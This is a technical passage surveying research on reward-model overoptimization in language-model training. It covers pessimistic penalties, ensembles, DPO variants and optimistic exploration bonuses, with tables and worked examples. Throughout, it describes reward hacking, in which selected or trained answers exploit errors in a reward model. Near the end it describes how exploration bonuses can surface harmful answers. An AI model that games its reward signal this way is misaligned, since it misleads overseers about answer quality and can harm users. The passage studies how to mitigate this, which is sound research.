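Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model and OASST, a small open model, as the main reward model. They tested values of N up to 512 on GSM8K, on the harder maths problems of MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first at the best N for each method and then at N = 512.

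| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty adds 9.6 percentage points at N = 512. It doesn't remove overoptimization altogether, since accuracy still falls by 1.5 points from its peak. (The 15.5% improvement that Yu and colleagues report appears to compare the combination's peak with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512.)

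The penalty's weight ranged from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone). Accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2% at 0 to a peak of 81.0% at 0.8, then fell to 79.8% at 1. The choice of representation also mattered, since accuracy never exceeded 74.9% when the predictor had to reproduce a random network instead of the reward model's representations.

The larger predictors had about half the error of the simplified ones on their training task, but selection with them was less accurate. At N = 512, it was 78.4% to 80.2% accurate with the larger predictors and 81.3% to 82.2% with the simplified ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that a very capable predictor also reproduces unusual answers well, so its error no longer marks them as unusual. The error is a useful warning signal, but it is hard to interpret as a probability because its size depends on how good the predictor is.

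### What the penalty detects

Yu and colleagues give two examples from GSM8K, each with 1,000 candidate answers. In the first, the reward model ranked first a long calculation about laundry that reached the wrong result. The penalty moved that answer down to 996th place. In the second, the penalty moved a short, correct answer about a pet shop from 976th place to first.

The two answers also differed in format. The instructions asked for the final number after four hash signs, which only the pet-shop answer included. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues explain that many answers to the easier problems contain the right number in the wrong format, and that the penalty filters these out. A simple format check could therefore produce some of the improvement. Their additional comparisons are with other sampling methods, so they don't show how much of the improvement would remain after such a check.

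On BIG-Bench Hard, the problem is with the reward model itself. Accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as N increased, so the highest scores went almost entirely to wrong answers. If the scores had been unrelated to correctness, accuracy would have been the same for every N. Pessimism applies a safety margin to a score because the score is a rough estimate, but here the score was misleading, and adding the reward model to the penalty halved accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%.

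The predictor had not been trained on these tasks either. Selecting by the penalty alone means choosing the answer that looks most like a typical GSM8K answer, which resembles copying the most frequent choice in a fixed record. This limited the errors here, but 78% of the answers were still wrong. A developer would have to test on tasks with known answers to discover that the reward model should get no weight.

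Yu and colleagues also prove that their method beats best-of-N in a simplified model with linear rewards and normally distributed answers. As N grows, their method comes ever closer to picking the best available answer. But ordinary best-of-N also keeps improving in that model, achieving a fixed fraction of the possible gain, whatever N is. The theorem therefore supports the penalty but doesn't explain why best-of-N declines in the experiments.

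Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a similar signal during training. They train the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict human preferences. In the representation that remains, answers that exploit the reward model lie far from those the language model gave before reinforcement learning. Penalizing this distance is equivalent to a form of pessimism. Developers can also use the share of answers that are outliers to decide when to stop training.

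Both methods also penalize unusual good answers, much as the cautious robot would avoid the pot of gold. A correct solution that uses a rare method may be as unfamiliar to the predictor as nonsense. This mainly hurts users with uncommon requests.

### Limiting how much a high score can do

A system can also be pessimistic without estimating the uncertainty of each answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit how much more often the system may return an answer than the original language model would. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ as the original model's probability for answer $y$, their method aims for the probabilities

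$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\tau}{\beta}\right\},$$

where the threshold $\tau$ makes them sum to one and a larger $\beta$ makes the method more cautious. These probabilities maximise the average score minus a charge based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than the KL divergence does.

In the example with one overrated answer in a thousand, suppose that answer scores 10 and all the others score 1. Best-of-N with 5,000 answers returns it 99% of the time. Under the usual KL penalty with $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy still returns it 89% of the time. Under the chi-squared penalty with the same $\beta$, its probability rises from 0.1% to only 1%, because the multiplier on the original probability grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially.

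The system can't list every answer, so it estimates $\tau$ from a sample of N answers. It then goes through answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to the multiplier. A larger N makes the result more accurate without making the choice greedier.

In best-of-N, N affects both how likely good answers are to appear and how many of the reward model's errors the system finds. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the method's loss in which the part due to missing good answers shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, while the part due to reward model errors grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. Their own method has a guarantee that does not get worse as N grows and is the best possible, up to a constant, given the reward model's average error and how well the original model covers good answers. But to achieve it, a developer has to choose $\beta$ using quantities that are usually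 unknown.

In experiments, the pessimistic method's advantage over best-of-N depended on the reward model. With the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K and 8,192 answers, best-of-N using the OASST reward model reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unaided model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for their method but kept N fixed for best-of-N, which favours their method. They suspect that best-of-N did well because the tasks had only right and wrong answers. Their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal for such tasks if N is well chosen.

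This kind of pessimism treats rare answers with the same score alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be unreliable on them. If the answer that scored 10 really is excellent, the system still returns it only 1% of the time. Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative for this reason. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates reward hacking, but acknowledges that this variant may also be too conservative in practice.

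*Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts the degree of pessimism for each prompt according to how the highest scores are distributed. This could preserve more good answers, but the estimate rests on a handful of top scores and is therefore noisy. A simpler compromise is to choose at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely. In the robot experiments of *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, with 75 candidates per choice, this helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error. (This isn't posterior sampling, because the probabilities depend only on the scores.)

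### Three ways to combine several reward models

If developers train several reward models, the models' disagreement about each answer measures uncertainty about it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores from such an ensemble: taking the mean score, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean.

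An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization under the two pessimistic rules. Selecting by the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization when 25% of the training labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

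Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are versions of one formula. They treat an answer's reward as a probability distribution $p$ and imagine an adversary who can replace it with a less favourable distribution $Q$. The adversary pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The worst the adversary can do gives the effective reward

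$$\tilde r_{\text{pess}} = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $\beta$ is very large, changing the distribution is too expensive and the effective reward is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the minimum rule. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes

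$$\tilde r_{\text{pess}} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}, \qquad \tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The first expression is the mean-minus-variance rule with its multiplier set to $1/(2\beta)$. The second is an optimistic counterpart, which comes from reversing both minus signs in the general formula.

For example, suppose answer X has a mean reward of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while answer Y has a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 1.0.

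| | Pessimistic value of X | Pessimistic value of Y | Pessimistic choice | Optimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.96 | 1.60 | X | Y |
| $\beta = 5$ | 2.00 | 2.50 | Y | Y |

The pessimistic choice changes at $\beta = 0.8$. Expected reward would favour Y at every $\beta$, since only the average matters for a single decision. Hahami and colleagues derive the optimistic version from Bayesian reasoning, but it averages $e^{r/\beta}$ instead of the reward, so uncertainty counts in an answer's favour.

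They also use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for the KL penalty in training, which they describe as a simplification. Relaxing the KL penalty therefore also increases pessimism about rewards. Suppose the original language model gives X and Y equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.5. The model would choose Y 77% of the time if trained on the mean rewards, but 33% of the time if trained on the pessimistic rewards. There may be good reasons to link the two settings, but their best values may differ because one concerns how far the model may move and the other how much to distrust the rewards.

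### Small ensembles and poor calibration

The formula works well only if the estimate of $\sigma^2$ is accurate. Hahami and colleagues point out that with five ensemble members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the system chooses X only if its estimate of Y's variance is above 0.64. The true variance is 1, but five members would give an estimate below 0.64 about 37% of the time, even if all the other numbers were exactly right.

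The normal approximation can also fail badly when the ensemble's scores split into two groups. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 3 and two give it −1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the general formula gives an effective reward of about −0.7. The mean-minus-variance version gives −4.9, far below the lowest of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the mean-minus-variance version as the default because small ensembles give very poor estimates of the distribution's finer shape. Their paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't test whether $1/(2\beta)$ is a better multiplier than one that developers tune.

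A reward model's uncertainty can also be poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match how often the model is wrong. Standard comparison data record only which answer the rater preferred, so a rater who was 51% sure produces the same label as one who was 99% sure. Hahami and colleagues identify this as a cause of poor calibration. They suggest training on graded confidence instead, which AI raters can easily provide.

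*RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. It counted how often a model was confidently right and how often it was confidently wrong, treating a model as confident when its plausible reward ranges for the two answers did not overlap. The model's size and starting point mattered most. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose language models, and the results suggest that they would have done better with models already tuned for judging answers.

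Best-of-N always returns the highest-scoring answer, so the reward model needs to be well calibrated among top scores, not just on average. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore uses calibration among those scores to warn of reward hacking.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Disagreement reveals an error only if some members of the ensemble don't make it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this means for selection. If $J$ reward models each have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the error of their mean score has variance

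$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Ten reward models with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are worth less than two independent ones, and adding more models never raises that above two.

The correlation also distorts the penalty for disagreement. Suppose five reward models each have an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the variance among their scores is about 1, and the error of their mean has a variance of only 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance among the scores falls to about 0.2, but the variance of the mean's error rises to 0.84. The pessimistic penalty therefore shrinks as the correlation rises, even though the mean becomes less accurate.

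Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the reward models share. Suppose every reward model overrates long answers by the same amount. The scores would be exactly the same if long answers really were better by that amount. The minimum rule doesn't help either, because even the lowest score is too high. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact check of a mathematical result. A single imperfect judge isn't enough, because its own errors look like errors that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab recommend comparing the scores against two judges of very different kinds.

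According to Hahami and colleagues, a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the members sometimes all made the same error. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before fine-tuning than when they differed only in how developers fine-tuned them. Hahami and colleagues add that, in the same study, taking the minimum of the members' scores sometimes did worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

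This matters for ensembles that save compute by having several small output networks share one large model. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined such an ensemble in a system that predicts a robot's movements. Each member shared 89% of its parameters with the others, so their disagreement couldn't reflect any uncertainty that the shared part didn't capture. Using five fully separate models roughly halved the mismatch between error and disagreement, but their disagreement was still not a reliable margin of error.

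### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Many developers do without a separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model to assign relatively more probability to the answers raters preferred. The change in an answer's probability serves as an implicit reward, proportional to $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. DPO also overoptimizes, because it treats this implicit reward as accurate even for answers with little evidence.

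*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) builds pessimism into Direct Preference Optimization with an ensemble called PEPO. PEPO divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one lightweight version of the language model on each, with a slightly more cautious training objective. It bases each answer's probability on the lowest that any member assigns to it, after a correction that puts the members on a common scale.

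The system can draw answers from this distribution without listing them all. One member proposes an answer, and the system accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives it, divided by the proposer's. Suppose three members give an answer probabilities of 30%, 25% and 2%. If the first member proposes it, the system accepts it about 7% of the time, ignoring the correction. The system usually accepts an answer to which all three members give a high probability.

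In tests on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, DPO's win rate against the original model rose for a few rounds of training and then fell sharply. PEPO's rose and then stayed level, using an ensemble of three members for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. At its best, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the original Llama model and 87.2% with the original Mistral. A version of DPO with a chi-squared penalty won 70.7% and 82.8%. Stopping DPO early didn't solve the problem, because using the error on held-out comparisons to decide when to stop, as is usual, led to a worse version of the model.

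Like the earlier guarantees for pessimism on fixed data, PEPO's guarantee requires the comparisons to cover only one good way of answering. But it applies only if the prompts and answers are few enough to list, and even then it requires a large ensemble. For 1,000 prompts with 10 possible answers each, the theorem requires 51 members at 95% confidence, while the experiments used two or three. Adding more members made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, since each member had less data to learn from. The main experiments also combined the members' probabilities word by word, which is faster than the exact procedure but only approximates it.

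Training the ensemble's members on separate subsets of the data protects against chance errors from a small sample, but not against a preference that most raters share. If raters generally favour confident answers, every member will learn that preference, and the members will agree in overrating answers that are confident but wrong.

When the members disagree, the exact procedure rejects most proposals and takes longer to produce an answer. Barla and colleagues propose that if the system has accepted nothing after a set number of attempts, it could tell the user that it doesn't know.

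## Optimistic bonuses in training on human comparisons

PEPO learns from comparisons that people have already made, while in online RLHF developers can collect more. In each round, the current model writes two answers to each prompt, raters pick the better one, and the developers retrain the model on all the comparisons so far. If nobody knows how good an unusual answer is, the model can write it and raters can compare it with another answer.

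Whether this ever happens depends on where the answers come from. In online DPO, the simplest version, the current model generates both answers, and nothing encourages exploration beyond the randomness of its sampling.

### Why a model may never try its best answer

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model writes B once in 100,000 attempts. People value B more than A by 1, and the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, is 0.05. If the developers knew the rewards, the best policy under the penalty would multiply the odds of B by $e^{1/0.05}$, or about 485 million, so the model would almost always write B. But 10,000 pairs of answers have only an 18% chance of including B. Otherwise, the raters only compare A with A, and the model learns nothing.

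*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that online DPO can fail in this way. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a two-answer problem in which, with a fixed positive probability, every model in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds is at least 1/8 worse than the best one. For $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds of one comparison each. The same holds if the developers collect comparisons in large batches.

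### A bonus for leaving familiar answers

An optimistic system would assume that B is as good as the evidence allows. Computing an upper confidence bound for every answer is impractical with a neural network, so researchers have looked for a way to build optimism into the training objective. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, choose the reward function

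$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \big\{\ell(r) - s\,\alpha\,J^*(r)\big\}.$$

Here $\ell(r)$ measures how badly $r$ fits the raters' choices, $J^*(r)$ is the highest value, after the KL penalty, that any policy could achieve if $r$ were correct, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bonus. Setting $s = +1$ favors reward functions with high $J^*(r)$, which is a form of optimism, while $s = -1$ favors those with low $J^*(r)$, which is a form of pessimism.

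Comparisons don't reveal absolute rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would raise $J^*$ without changing the fit. Cen and colleagues rule this out by requiring that rewards average zero over a fixed "calibration" distribution of answers, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. As in DPO, they can then train the language model directly, by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-)}\right) + s\,\alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

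The first term is the ordinary DPO objective. In comparison $i$, raters preferred $y_i^+$ to $y_i^-$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function that turns a difference in reward into a probability. The second term, with $s = +1$, penalises the model for giving probability to calibration answers. If these come from the reference model, the "bonus" for unusual answers works by penalising familiar ones.

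For example, suppose the reference model gives B 10% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 1, and the reference model supplies the calibration answers. The table shows how often the trained model would give B if B had won three quarters of its comparisons with A.

| Comparisons of A with B | Optimistic ($s = +1$) | No bonus | Pessimistic ($s = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 50% | 35% |
| 100 | 51% | 50% | 49% |

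The bonus has a large effect when there is little evidence and almost none when there is plenty, as it should. But it isn't quite an upper confidence bound, because it pushes the model away from the reference model in whichever direction the evidence points, unless $\alpha$ is large enough to override the evidence. If B had won only one of the four comparisons, for example, the bonus would lower its share slightly, from 1.2% to 1.0%, although B could easily still be the better answer.

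Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, adds a very similar term, $\alpha\sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i)$, where $\tilde y_i$ is an answer from the reference model. In each round, raters compare such an answer with one from the current model. The guarantee for XPO avoids the factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ that makes online DPO slow. The shortfall of its best model shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{C/T}$ after $T$ rounds, where $C$ measures how many different kinds of answer there are to explore. In the two-answer problem, $C$ is at most 2 no matter how rare B is.

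The guarantee assumes that training finds the true minimum of the objective, which may be hard. While nearly all the reference answers are A, the pull towards B is proportional to the probability that the model already gives B. If that probability is one in 100,000, the pull would have almost no effect on ordinary gradient training. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus makes the problem non-convex, and they expect it to become harder to solve as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when exploration is most needed.

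The measured gains are small. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, while the same procedure without a bonus scored 27.3%. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, XPO scored 27.2% and the version without a bonus scored 24.9%. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can vary by 3 to 4 points between training runs that differ only in their random seeds. Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) scored at best 22.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.2% for DPO.

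### Why a common form of the bonus adds nothing

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examined the formula behind these methods and found that, taken literally, it has no effect. Their lemma concerns the bonus $J^*(r)$ without calibration. Under a KL penalty this equals

$$J^*(r) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

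With DPO's implicit reward, $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, the term $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Averaging this ratio over the reference model's answers gives the sum of the probabilities $\pi(y)$, which is 1. The bonus is therefore $\beta\log 1 = 0$ for every model, so training produces the same policies as it would without one.

We can check this by hand with two answers. Suppose the reference model gives A 90% and B 10%, and a new model gives each 50%. The ratios are 0.56 for A and 5 for B, and their average is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 = 1. If the new model instead gives B 90%, the ratios are 0.11 and 9, and the average is again 1, because A's contribution to the bonus falls by as much as B's rises.

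Li and colleagues also considered ways to measure distance from the reference model other than the usual KL penalty. For all the others in the family they studied, the bonus is highest when the new model is identical to the reference model, so the formula discourages exploration.

The lemma doesn't show that VPO and XPO fail, because calibration fixes the constant that would otherwise cancel the bonus. With calibration answers from the reference model, the bonus becomes $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which grows as the new model moves away from the reference model. Li and colleagues object that the practical version of VPO instead uses answers that lost a comparison, and that these don't satisfy the calibration requirement. But they agree that the earlier bonuses work as their designers implemented them. The failure is in the general formula, so it matters mainly to someone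 who implements that formula directly or uses it with a different penalty.

### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues define optimism by a condition on the bonus. The rarer an answer was in past sampling, the more the bonus should favour raising its probability. In practice they use the reference model's probabilities as a stand-in for past sampling. Their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) is

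$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u(y) f'(u(y)) - f(u(y))\big],$$

where the function $f$ defines the penalty for distance from the reference model, and the designer chooses $u$. If $u$ depends only on $\pi(y)$, it has to fall as $\pi(y)$ rises and stay above a certain minimum. For the KL penalty, the expression in brackets simplifies to $u(y) - 1$, so the bonus is the average of $u$ over the reference model's answers, minus a constant. Two of the versions that Li and colleagues tested use $u = 2 - \pi$ and $u = 1/\pi$.

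The table compares these bonuses in the two-answer example, with $\beta = 1$. All values are relative to a model identical to the reference model.

| Probability of B | Formula without calibration | Calibrated to the reference model | GEB, $u = 2 - \pi$ | GEB, $u = 1/\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 8.91 |
| 10% (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 1.76 | 0.64 | 7.11 |

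Only the version with $u = 2 - \pi$ consistently favours the rarer answer. With $u = 1/\pi$, a model that almost never gives B gets a larger bonus than one that almost always does, even though this version satisfies Li and colleagues' condition. The condition applies to each answer separately and leaves out the requirement that probabilities sum to one.

In their experiments, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to answers that lost a comparison, so it doesn't push down an unusual answer that won. They trained two language models for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human raters, and measured how often the result beat the original model. These are the win rates under the KL penalty:

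| Training method | Mistral (7 billion parameters) | Llama (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7% to 81.0% | 74.3% to 75.0% |

Over five runs, the average gain over DPO was 2.1 to 3.1 points for Mistral and 1.0 to 1.7 for Llama. Part of the gain comes from the restriction to losing answers. For Mistral with $u = 2 - \pi$, GEB gained 2.6 points over DPO with the restriction and 1.4 without it. The bonuses barely increased the variety of the answers. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 84.2% without a bonus and at most 84.5% with one.

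A test on mathematics gives stronger evidence, because Li and colleagues designed it to make good answers rare. They kept 12,000 problems that the model Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two attempts, and a program checked the answers. Afterwards they gave each trained model 16 attempts at every problem in three benchmarks. On average, the model trained without a bonus solved 56.9% of the problems, and those trained with GEB solved 61.9% to 62.8%. The gain was largest on the two harder benchmarks.

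### Posterior sampling for comparisons

Posterior sampling needs no bonus. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, give a version for tasks with several steps. The system uses raters' choices to form a posterior over functions that estimate the long-run value of each action, then draws one function and acts on it. Raters compare the whole resulting sequence of actions with one from an older policy.

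Feng and Fu prove that Bayesian regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. They count both sequences in each comparison toward regret, which is appropriate if somebody is affected by both. They don't include a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the guarantee applies to people's actual reward.

The bound also depends on how much raters' choices reveal. If one answer is much better than another, raters pick it almost every time, and further comparisons provide little information about the size of the gap. Feng and Fu measure this with a constant $\kappa$, which is at least one divided by the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. They put $\kappa$ at 2 for the logistic curve, but it must be at least 4 because the curve's slope never exceeds a quarter. If total rewards can differ by 10, $\kappa$ has to be about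 22,000. The guarantee for XPO has a similar factor, which grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The larger obstacle in practice is drawing samples from a posterior over functions as complex as a language model.

### When greedy training is enough

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty the system may need neither a bonus nor a posterior. In each round, raters compare an answer from the current model with one from the reference model. The developers fit the reward function that best explains all the comparisons and compute the best policy for it, as if the estimate were exact. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Without a KL penalty, no method can guarantee better than square-root growth.

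The greedy rule failed badly in earlier examples because it stopped trying some options altogether, which the KL penalty prevents here. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that the reference model gives 10% of the time keeps a probability between 3.7% and 27%, whatever the reward estimates are. The model therefore keeps trying that answer occasionally and can discover that an estimate was wrong.

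The same limits explain why the result doesn't contradict the failure of online DPO. The bound on regret contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta = 1$, about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$ and about 485 million for $\beta = 0.05$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the theorem allows the system to miss answer B for a very long time. An answer much rarer than one in 485 million could stay undiscovered for even longer, but this would hardly count as regret, because even the best policy under the KL penalty would rarely give it. The penalty makes missing a rare answer count for less in the theorem's measure of regret without making the answer easier to find, so somebody who would have been much better off with it still doesn't get it.

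Wu and colleagues also show that greedy training works on a fixed record, with no added pessimism. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$, rather than the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$. But the constant in that bound is about 120 for $\beta = 1$ and about 80 billion for $\beta = 0.1$, before multiplying by a measure of how poorly the record covers the reference model's answers. In their simulations, which used six actions and $\beta = 1$, a setting where greedy training should do well, the greedy method had slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods. They leave open whether the exponential factor in the bound is necessary.

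Whether developers should add a bonus depends mostly on $\beta$. If they intend to keep the model close to the reference model, ordinary randomness provides enough exploration, and a bonus adds complications for little gain. A bonus is worth considering when they want the model to find answers that the reference model almost never gives, such as solutions to hard mathematical problems.

### What kind of answer the bonus brings out

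These bonuses measure uncertainty only indirectly, by favouring answers that the reference model rarely gives. A clever proof is rare because it is hard to find, but an insult or instructions for making a poison may be rare because earlier training suppressed them. The bonuses treat both kinds of answer alike until raters have compared them.

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, $\beta$ is 0.05, and the bonus raises the answer's estimated reward by 0.3. The answer's odds rise by a factor of $e^{6}$, or about 400, so the model now gives it nearly 4% of the time. With 20,000 prompts in a round, raters would see it about 780 times instead of twice. Li and colleagues found that models trained with GEB gave answers about as coherent as those from models trained without it, but this doesn't rule out an increase in harmful answers, which can also be coherent.

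It therefore matters who reads these answers. A paid rater can know that some will be bad, and only has to judge them. The developers can also screen the prompts and withhold the worst answers. But a user who asks how much of a medicine to take may act on the reply. If a company collects comparisons by showing its users two answers and asking which is better, every experiment reaches someone who needed a good answer. XPO and greedy training use the reference model for one of the two, so at least one answer is ordinary, but the user may still follow the other.

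Optimism also concentrates these losses early. In Cen and colleagues' simulated bandits, VPO had slightly more regret than the method without a bonus over the first 100 rounds, but less in the long run. In a summarisation task, VPO's win rate during training fluctuated more as the bonus grew.

In the language-model experiments on VPO, XPO and GEB, automated judges compared the answers during training, so no person was exposed to them. But a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, which is why Yu and colleagues penalised unfamiliar answers. A bonus steers the model towards such answers, and an automated judge may rate bad ones highly. Human raters can make the same mistake. Xie and colleagues hope that exploration could take models beyond human ability, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. That is plausible for a proof or a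 program that somebody can check, but much less so for medical or legal advice whose consequences appear months later.

### Exploring with one model and releasing another

Developers can collect comparisons with one model and release another. Cen and colleagues' objective makes this simple, because changing the sign of $s$ turns optimism into pessimism. Developers could collect comparisons for several rounds with $s = +1$, showing the answers only to raters. They could then discard that model and train once more, starting from the reference model, on all the comparisons with $s = -1$.

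Pessimism on a fixed record does well only if the record covers something good, and optimistic collection makes this more likely. In the example with four comparisons, the exploring model gives B 99% of the time, so the raters' comparisons soon show whether B is good. If B still wins three quarters of the time after 100 comparisons, the pessimistic model gives it 49% of the time, up from 35% after four. If B turns out to be harmful, the released model can learn from the raters' rejections to avoid it. Without exploration, the record might contain no evidence about B.

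Cen and colleagues tested the optimistic and pessimistic versions of VPO in separate experiments. The pessimistic version did well on multiple-choice science questions, where its accuracy held steady while DPO's dropped significantly after 1,000 training steps. Their guarantee for this version assumes that one fixed policy produced all the answers in the record, so it doesn't directly cover a record from a model that kept changing in response to earlier comparisons.

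XPO already partly separates the two roles, since it returns whichever of its models has the highest value after the KL penalty. Developers can estimate that value on separate validation data, but it is an average, so a model that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts could easily score highest. Pessimistic training wouldn't reliably remove that answer either if the raters had liked it. Before release, the developers would still need to test specifically for harmful answers, including the kinds that the bonus made more common during data collection.

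## Choosing which pairs of answers to show human raters

Exploratory bonuses change what a language model writes, so that raters see answers they would otherwise have missed. Developers can also select more carefully which answers raters compare, without changing what the model writes. Many pairs give a reward model almost no new information, either because the two answers are essentially the same or because the reward model can already predict which one the rater will prefer.

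*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026) reports that a system at Google DeepMind needed less than a tenth of the usual number of comparisons when it chose its pairs carefully and learned continually. The paper projects a thousandfold reduction with more data, and describes efficient exploration as a cornerstone of the path to safe superintelligence.

### From sixteen answers to one comparison

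The language model starts as a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma that has not yet been trained on human comparisons. The system works through prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs, and the system sends one pair to a rater. After each batch, the system updates the reward model and then the language model, so the next answers come from a slightly different model.

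To find out where the reward model is unsure, Asghari and colleagues gave it 100 extra outputs, making it what is called an epistemic neural network. Each output is the sum of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the comparisons. The random weights make the 100 outputs differ at first. Learning brings the outputs closer together on answers like those raters have compared, but they continue to differ on unfamiliar answers. The additions enlarge the model by less than 5%.

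Each output $z$ gives its own probability $p_z(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that a rater will prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$. The system asks about the pair for which these probabilities vary most:

$$\arg\max_{y,y'} \; \mathrm{Var}_z\big[p_z(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

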